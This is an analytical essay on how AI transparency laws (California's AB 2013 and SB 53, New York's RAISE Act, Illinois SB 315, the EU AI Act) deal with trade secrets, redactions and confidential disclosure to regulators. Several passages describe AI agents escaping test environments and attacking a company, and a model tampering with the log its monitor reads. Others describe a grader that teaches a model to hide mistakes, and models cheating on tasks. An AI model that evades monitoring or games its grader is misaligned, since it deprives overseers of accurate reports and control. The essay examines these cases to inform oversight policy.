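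But the court blocked a requirement that companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which it considered too remote from the companies' own business. It also blocked mandatory reports on climate-related financial risk, because they require predictions and judgments about strategy. Both requirements probably failed strict scrutiny.

The ruling could make AI safety laws harder to defend. The number of times an AI agent escaped its test environment is a fact about a company's own operations, but a lab's estimate of the chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe is a prediction, much like those in a climate risk report. A state that forced labs to publish such estimates could claim a much stronger interest than informing investors, but it might also have to explain why a confidential report to a regulator would not be enough.

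Hattingh expected California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, to be less vulnerable to legal challenges than a law on training data. But he was writing about trade secrets, ten months before *Sanchez*.

### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 is the first of these AI disclosure laws to reach the Ninth Circuit. The governor signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. This requirement applies to systems released since January 2022.

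The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the twelve topics that a summary must cover. The developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets and describe how the datasets serve the system's purpose, what types of data they contain and roughly how many data points they include. It must also say whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it bought or licensed the datasets. The remaining topics are cleaning and processing, the period of collection, the date of first use and any use of synthetic data.

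The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defense but has no exemption for trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not require a searchable list of individual works. An illustrator therefore could not use a summary to confirm that a model had trained on her drawings. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

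xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published a brief summary of its data the next day. It claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague to follow. In its request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law during the lawsuit, xAI called AB 2013 "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

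On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that xAI had not shown it would probably win, which it had to do to get the injunction. He accepted that xAI had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to bring the case, because the company had made clear it did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives a detailed account of the order.

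The takings claim failed because xAI described the industry instead of its own datasets. In its complaint, xAI explained that differences between companies' datasets can be valuable, but never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or distinctively cleaned. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that Bernal criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, so xAI may still be able to prove its claim with more specific evidence.

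Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that it cannot. But OpenAI's summary also shows how little a company can get away with disclosing. According to Popular AI, it covers all of OpenAI's systems together and sorts the data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This reveals almost nothing to a competitor or to someone trying to judge the safety of a particular model.

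On speech, Bernal began with the Ninth Circuit's *Stolfi* decision, under which a law that makes a company speak directly to the public generally calls for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He thought the summaries were probably commercial because they help customers choose between AI models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model had been trained on medical data. He was tempted to use the lenient *Zauderer* test but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

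xAI argued that the information would be of no use to consumers, and Bernal found that hard to believe. But he left open whether the law demands more than it needs to. In his view xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which is less than a likelihood.

The vagueness claim fared worse. xAI objected that the statute does not define "dataset", but it had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. Bernal also thought the twelve topics gave developers enough guidance, even though the list is not exhaustive.

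xAI appealed. It wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, and it argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California told the court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state. As Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, it favors a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

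Whitmer and Rashkovich, one of whom represents outside parties that support California in the case, compare the summaries to ingredient labels. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), they recall that researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset behind an early image generator. This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect training data, but a weaker one for AB 2013, because the researchers had access to the dataset itself, and a summary of its sources would probably not have revealed the images.

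The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the court's rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. If California wins the appeal, xAI can still return to his court with better evidence about its data.

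### Secrets in a federal agency's files

A lab may prefer to tell the government something in confidence. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, often called the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and can lose their job, pay a fine or go to prison for up to a year. Section 1905 no longer applies if Congress passes a law that lets an agency publish the information. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the statute is not a promise of confidentiality to companies that submit data.

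The other risk is a request from a journalist or competitor under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which generally entitles anyone to federal records. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it received from outside the government. Until 2019, many courts held that a company's mandatory submissions were confidential only if releasing them would cause substantial competitive harm or certain other harms.

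The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual shops received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary, so a careful lab would get one in writing.

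This makes it much easier for a lab to keep an incident report from the public. The lab has to show only that it treats such reports as private and received an assurance of privacy, and no longer that a rival could profit from the report. According to Mondaq, an appeals court held in a 2023 case about the Federal Aviation Administration that broad promises of transparency do not mean that a company has agreed to the release of specific confidential information. A lab could therefore advertise its transparency and still ask an agency to withhold its filings.

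### Exceptions for the public interest

Kilic, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, thinks the law protects AI secrets too broadly. In the United States, companies can claim protection for source code, algorithms, training materials and datasets. These claims have become easier to make and harder to dispute, and they block access to information that people need to assess bias or protect public health and safety. Patent and copyright law have well-defined limits and exceptions. Kilic wants trade secret law to have them too, including exceptions for the public interest.

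Kilic's account of the law's history supports the idea that countries are free to do this. During the TRIPS negotiations, the United States wanted the agreement to recognize trade secrets as property. The final agreement instead refers only to "undisclosed information" and treats its misuse as a form of unfair competition, as continental European law traditionally has. On Kilic's reading, TRIPS requires countries only to offer remedies against dishonest commercial practices. It is not obvious that a researcher who reveals that a model is dangerous has committed a dishonest commercial practice.

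Trade secret protection already has some exceptions. The EU Directive has one for whistleblowing and another for protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognizes. In the United States, the EPA may publish pesticide formulas in some circumstances, and the National Transportation Safety Board may release accident data that include trade secrets.

An exception might stop an AI lab from winning a trade secret claim against an evaluator who published evidence of a serious danger, but the lab might still be able to sue for breach of contract. The exception would also help only people who already had the information, since it would not require the lab to disclose anything.

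A clear exception could still help indirectly. Under *Monsanto*, a company's rights depend partly on what it could reasonably expect, and Judge Bea relied on Oregon's long-standing exception when he rejected the drug companies' takings claim. If legislators adopt an exception now, labs will find it harder to argue later that they expected complete secrecy for methods they had not yet developed.

In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) agree that the public has a right to know about AI systems but think carve-outs from trade secret law would be uncertain, over-inclusive and ineffective. They would rather give third parties a role in AI transparency and create some form of public-interest stewardship.

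An example illustrates their objections. Suppose an evaluator finds that a flaw in a lab's grader taught a model to hide its mistakes. If the law had an exception for "matters of public interest", the evaluator would not know before publishing whether a court would apply it to the grader's code. An exception for everything relevant to AI safety could expose most of the training recipe. A steward with access to the code could instead publish a description of the flaw and withhold the rest.

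The objections are weaker against a narrow exception, such as one modeled on the rule for transport accidents and limited to the causes of serious incidents. Stewardship is also difficult, because the steward would need access to the lab's records and the power to publish over the lab's objection. Granting these would probably take legislation, which a lab could challenge with the constitutional arguments xAI has made against AB 2013.

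## Public reports with redactions

The simplest way to combine disclosure with secrecy is for the developer to publish a report and remove the parts it wants to keep secret. This takes little work, and the developer doesn't have to give outsiders access. But the developer chooses what to remove, and readers can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or an embarrassing result.

### Anthropic's proposal of 2025

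*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) proposed a law of this kind for the largest developers. Each would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models act autonomously in harmful ways or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It would certify that it follows the framework, and lying about this would be illegal. With each new model, it would also publish a system card, which summarizes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had similar frameworks, so the law would mainly have stopped them from weakening or dropping those frameworks.

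Anthropic proposed different redaction rules for a developer's framework and its system cards. The developer could remove "sensitive information" from the framework, a term that could cover almost anything. It could remove information from a system card only if that information might compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model. Under that wording, commercial value alone would not justify removing the description of a harmless test. But the developer only had to summarize its tests, so it could omit the description anyway.

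### What three states require

Three states have since passed such laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Illinois law doesn't require developers to publish a framework until 2028.

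The laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law, like the other two, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Any developer of such a model must publish basic facts at release, such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. Only the large developers must publish a framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

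A lab that spends billions on research but sells very little doesn't have to publish anything about risk. Anthropic had suggested thresholds that would have covered such a lab, at about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

The required reports need to cover only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer would have to report that a model often cheats on programming tasks only if the cheating affected one of these risks. Developers also don't have to publish a report until they make the model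 available to others. If a large developer uses a model only internally, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state in confidence.

### The redaction clauses

All three laws let a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They do not list embarrassment or fear of lawsuits as reasons to redact. None of the laws defines a trade secret, although an earlier New York State Senate bill did, in terms close to the federal statute's.

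The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. This exception is sometimes unavoidable, because a lab that wrote "we have removed our account of how the model reasons without text" would give away the secret.

The table compares the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

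| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish information about catastrophic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including testing, safeguards and internal use | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | As in California |
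| Report with each new model | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Same | Same |
| Description and justification | Required, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | Same | Same |
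| How long the developer keeps what it removed | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, but longer for audit reports |
| Who may inspect the full version | The redaction clause names nobody | The redaction clause names nobody | An outside auditor |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The laws differ most in who may inspect the unredacted version. As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act's redaction clause only requires developers to keep the removed information. An attorney general could probably still demand it in an investigation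 or lawsuit, but would need a reason to start one.

Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors each year and give them full access. The developer may make the auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It then publishes the audit report "with appropriate redactions" and sends the state the same redacted version. The Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to have some, but it does not require developers to hand them over.

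### Hattingh's objection

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, warned that trade secret exemptions could leave such reports nearly empty. He wrote in September 2025 about draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. He lists possible trade secrets, including failed experiments, a lab's standing instructions to its model, and even the fact that a lab is pursuing a particular capability.

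A redaction can therefore be legal and still hide what the public most needs to know. Hattingh imagines a lab that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could recreate from its basic premise. The lab could redact the entire description, and nobody outside the lab could then judge whether the test works.

He also expects labs to label too much information as trade secrets. Often nobody establishes whether something is a trade secret until the parties argue about it in court, so a lab that wants to hide a fact for some other reason needs only a plausible claim.

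Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is a public-interest exception, under which a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as public safety. The second is a review procedure in which the developer would send its redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to disclose the substance, and would then publish a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

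He considers the exception more important, partly because it would make later takings claims harder to win.

None of the three final laws contains the exception or the review procedure. When he wrote, all of the four bills except California's let the attorney general request an unredacted copy. New York later moved away from what he wanted on access to the full text.

Hattingh was also skeptical that auditors would police redactions, since developers choose their auditors and the auditors have much else to check. Illinois has tried to make its auditors independent by barring financial ties to the developer and payment that depends on the result. Auditors there must also check compliance with the section that contains the redaction clause, so they could report an unjustified redaction. But Illinois requires them to have expertise in AI safety, not trade secret law, and the developer can redact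 their report.

The enacted laws allow redactions that "are necessary", and a court can decide for itself whether they are. Hattingh understood the drafts to be weaker, allowing any redaction that the developer considers necessary. Under the final texts, an attorney general could argue that a developer who removed too much had failed to publish a compliant document. The laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that published its reassuring results and redacted the alarming ones might break this rule even if each redaction looked defensible.

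The penalties are unlikely to deter a lab with a valuable secret. If secrecy earned the lab $100 million a month, as in the earlier example, the maximum penalty for a first violation would equal about seven hours of that profit. Bad publicity might worry the lab more, but someone would first have to discover the violation.

### Omissions and redactions

Hattingh's exception would not be enough alone. In his example, the lab could no longer black out the description of its test on commercial grounds, but it could write a vaguer description from the start. He recognizes that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include and how to phrase it. He suggests that a law could list facts developers must disclose, such as the testing techniques readers need to judge whether the tests are adequate. Without such a list, banning redactions may produce shorter reports.

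OpenAI's summary under AB 2013, California's law on training data, suggests that vagueness is a bigger problem than redaction. The law required so little detail that OpenAI had nothing to redact. SB 53 likewise requires only "summaries" of risk assessments, and a lab can shorten a summary without marking what it left out. New York's act requires frameworks "in detail", which gives an attorney general a somewhat stronger basis for enforcement, although the act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

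A marked redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. How much more they learn depends on how carefully the developer makes the cut. Suppose a lab's internal report contains this passage:

> In 14 of 200 trials, the model altered the log that its monitor reads. Retraining it with the Larkspur grader reduced this to 2.

The lab could replace "the Larkspur grader" with "[name of training tool, trade secret]". Readers would still learn that the model tampered with its monitoring in 7% of trials and that retraining reduced this to 1%. If the lab instead replaced the whole passage with "[details of training, trade secret]", readers would not learn about the tampering. That label would be misleading, because only the tool's name is a trade secret. The laws allow only necessary redactions, so the longer one should be illegal, but readers who see only the label could not tell.

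The laws do not set a format for redactions. A developer could label each one, or perhaps only state at the start that it had removed trade secrets throughout. With only the general statement, readers could not tell whether a missing number was the cost of a test or its result. A regulator could fix this with little effort by requiring the developer to mark the place of each cut and give its approximate length, subject and legal ground.

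Some reports may fall outside these rules. The redaction clause in SB 53 covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with that part of the law, which requires only summaries of risk assessments. Anthropic published a redacted Risk Report in August 2026, which METR reviewed. If a lab complies through a system card and voluntarily publishes a longer risk report, it probably has no duty under the clause to explain redactions in the longer report, but it does have that duty if it relies on the risk report to comply. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies in either case.

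### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include all the models discussed here, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template that sets the level of detail, so companies have less to decide.

The template asks for the amount of data only in broad ranges. Developers must name the large public datasets they used. For material they collected from the web themselves, they must describe their crawlers (the programs that fetch pages) and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also say whether they used licensed material, data from their own users, or synthetic data (generated by other AI models). They must explain how they handled copyright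 owners' requests to exclude their work and how they removed illegal content.

The template protects trade secrets mainly by requiring less detail about the more sensitive sources. A developer does not have to name the publishers it licensed material from, reveal what share of the training mixture came from each source, or list individual works.

This last point is the main problem for rightsholders. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), a republished version of the analysis by Warso and Gahntz, argued before the template existed that rightsholders need to find out which works a developer used. A list of domains often doesn't show this. A developer that took material from a million domains would name only 100,000 of them, and a photographer's small website would probably be left out. If her pictures were on a large photo-sharing site, she would learn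 that the developer had used the site but not whether it had used her pictures.

Developers object that even a summary can help their competitors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the exact content of training data very sensitive in a fast-moving market. Open Future replies that companies should have to justify secrecy separately for each kind of information. They would first have to show that the information meets the legal definition of a trade secret, and the public interest in disclosure could still outweigh their claim.

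Open Future argues that data from publicly accessible websites can hardly be secret. That is true of each page, but EU law also protects secret combinations of public parts, and a lab may have spent a lot of money finding out which sites are worth using. Open Future counts it as a benefit that the summaries could help start-ups find good data to license, but an established lab would consider this a harm. The harm is probably modest, because a list of domains doesn't show each domain's share of the data or how the lab filtered it.

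The template is less useful for judging dangerous capabilities. Open Future wanted developers to describe how they filter training data because filtering can greatly change what a model learns. Developers use the template to describe how they removed illegal content, but research papers on dangerous viruses are usually legal. A lab could therefore complete the template without revealing whether it had removed such papers.

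## Confidential disclosure to regulators and courts

A lab that doesn't tell the public whether it trained on research papers about dangerous viruses can still tell a regulator. The law can require the lab to answer and the officials to keep the answer confidential, so that competitors don't learn it. Governments have supervised banks this way for more than a century. But the public has to trust that the lab's answer was complete and that the officials understood it.

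### How the AI Act reaches a lab's secrets

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It starts with written questions under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to assess its compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the official text, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

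Suppose a lab's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked a company in France. The AI Office could ask for the agents' logs and the lab's monitoring rules. If the office saw signs in the logs that a badly built grader had rewarded the attack, it might also need the grader's code, which is probably a trade secret. Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets, so the lab would have to hand over the code if the office needed it to assess compliance.

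The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself if written answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a "systemic" risk, such as a loss of control or help with large cyberattacks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

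The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask a lab for a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation. The Commission may ask for everything that the lab's own employees can access, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also require the lab to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, since the lab could otherwise train the model on the evaluators' questions.

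Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain adequate security. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the lab or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem, since evaluators who have experience with frontier models often gained it under contracts with labs. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a lab can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent enough.

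A developer that refuses to answer, misleads the Commission or denies it access risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, or roughly six months of the extra profit in the earlier example of a valuable secret. California's maximum for a first violation came to about seven hours of that profit. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

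Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the lab its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The lab may also see the evidence, which can include other companies' secrets. In the example, if the French company had given the Commission a description of its network defenses, the lab would receive a redacted copy. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the lab could normally read the full text, perhaps only at the Commission's premises, but could not show it to their client. If one of them took a job with the lab or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission would have to be told.

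### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to send the AI Office a "Model Report", normally by the time it releases such a model.

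The report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also describes the tests and safeguards, and includes samples of the model's answers from the most relevant tests and any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outsider evaluated the model, the developer must justify this. The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

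The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory publishes a summary if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A lab could therefore describe its reinforcement-learning environments to the AI Office and leave them out of the public version.

Even an unredacted report contains only what the lab chose to write. An open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* criticizes the whole system on similar grounds, pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The three civil-society groups behind the letter, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results independently.

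### The first requests

The AI Office first requested information under Article 91 in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the EU, so his date is probably right.

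One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these requests went to leading developers but did not name them. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

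The August requests were probably binding, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that the AI Office can send two kinds of request about certain finished AI systems, and that a company need not answer a "simple" one. But for general-purpose models, Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

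On November 6, while the AI Office was still analyzing the answers, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

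Confidential reporting hasn't replaced public information in practice. A company can report only what it has noticed, and journalists and victims may notice things it missed.

According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A lab may therefore have to tell the AI Office if its model no longer reasons in text, as in the earlier example.

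Regulators have had more trouble getting access to the models themselves. In the spring, before the AI Office had enforcement powers, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The EU eventually tested Mythos, but only after months of delay that followed US export control orders (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Threatening a lab with a fine does little if American law forbids it to give access.

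How early the Act applies is also disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. On that reading, it could investigate an escape like the one in the example, but perhaps not a dangerous model that stayed inside the lab.

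### Article 78 and secrecy claims

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the AI Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that the article also helps companies obstruct regulators. Authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define, while a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. In his view, the authority may then have to go to court before it sees the material, and the Act provides no quick way to resolve the dispute.

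Article 78 gives this argument less support than Gauci suggests. He treats strict necessity as a condition for disclosure, but the article, as he quotes it later in his essay, limits what authorities may request. A lab could argue that a request for its entire training code was excessive, but it could not refuse a necessary request merely because the answer was secret, since Article 78 protects secrets that an authority has already obtained. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of this duty of confidentiality, lists the effective implementation of the Act alongside trade secrets among the interests to protect.

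Gauci also gives no example of a company that used Article 78 to keep information from a regulator. The closest documented case so far is the months-long wait for Mythos, which reports attribute to export controls and the lack of enforcement powers.

He was right that the Act itself lacked a procedure. He proposed giving firms 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality, after which the authority would automatically get the material in a secure setting. The Commission's July regulation has a similar procedure for cases in which the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claimed secret, supply a redacted version and describe every redaction. If the company fails to do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret when there is an "overriding interest". It must first give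 the company a week to object and, if the company does, at least another week before disclosure.

But this procedure governs what the Commission may show to others, since the Commission already has the documents. It also covers only general-purpose models. National authorities will supervise most high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Gauci's criticism may still apply to them.

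### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, said that a fuller explanation would reveal its trade secrets.

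The Court held that the company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used the customer's data to reach the result. Saying how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but a complicated formula would not be.

If the company believed the explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court would then weigh the customer's right against the company's interest and decide how much the customer could see. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access in every case involving a trade secret.

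The Court left it to the authority, not the company, to balance the interests in each case, and the authority might conclude that the formula should remain secret. Gauci goes further and finds a presumption in favor of transparency in the judgment, which is a less safe reading. The ruling concerns individuals' rights over their data, so it gives the AI Office no new power over a lab. But a lab would now find it difficult to argue that EU law lets it judge its own secrecy claims.

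The same method would suit a dispute over a redacted safety report, and it resembles the attorney general review that Hattingh proposed. But someone must first have the right to bring the dispute. The credit applicant had a legal right to an explanation, whereas members of the public generally have no personal right to a lab's risk assessment.

### Confidential filings in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office.

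The filings are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request. Unlike FOIA's Exemption 4, this exemption doesn't require a lab to show that it kept the information private. The office may pass filings to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so.

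Labs must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office, generally within 15 days. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about these incidents. The law covers so few companies that the office may struggle to say anything informative without identifying one of them. SB 53 does not require a similar public report on risks from internal use.

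Under the filing requirement, the office receives a summary but has no right to demand the assessment behind it. The office mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so few of its staff are likely to have experience evaluating AI agents. If a lab reported in its summary that internal agents posed a low risk because a monitoring system had caught every escape attempt so far, the office would need to know how the lab had looked for attempts the system missed.

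The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can demand the underlying documents. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation it opened in the summer. The agency reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to subpoena other organizations later.

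The FTC has no special mandate over AI safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It might therefore have a case against a lab that told customers its agents ran in isolation when it knew they had escaped, but probably not against one that took large risks and described them honestly.

When the FTC subpoenas documents, federal law generally protects them from public release, including under FOIA, but lets the agency share them with Congress and other law enforcement bodies. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The public may learn almost nothing from an investigation that ends without a case, but if the FTC sues or settles, it normally publishes a complaint describing what it believes the company did.

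### Inspection under a court's supervision

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company can rarely block a demand by claiming trade secrecy. Instead, the judge issues a protective order limiting who may read the evidence and what they may do with it. The most sensitive material typically goes only to outside lawyers and approved experts, who may not show it to their own client. Darrell Issa fairly called such an order "just a promise", though a judge can punish a lawyer who breaks it.

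The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had used its articles to train models without permission. The Times needed to search the training data for its articles. OpenAI let experts for the Times and other newspapers do this in a controlled environment of two virtual machines (simulated computers running on OpenAI's systems), without giving them a copy of the data. In a separate case in California, a group of authors agreed to inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, and to bring no recording devices.

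In November 2024 the newspapers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search data from one of the machines. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had already spent more than 150 hours on the searches. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers said that without these they could not use the recovered data to show where OpenAI had used their articles, and they had to redo about a week of work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

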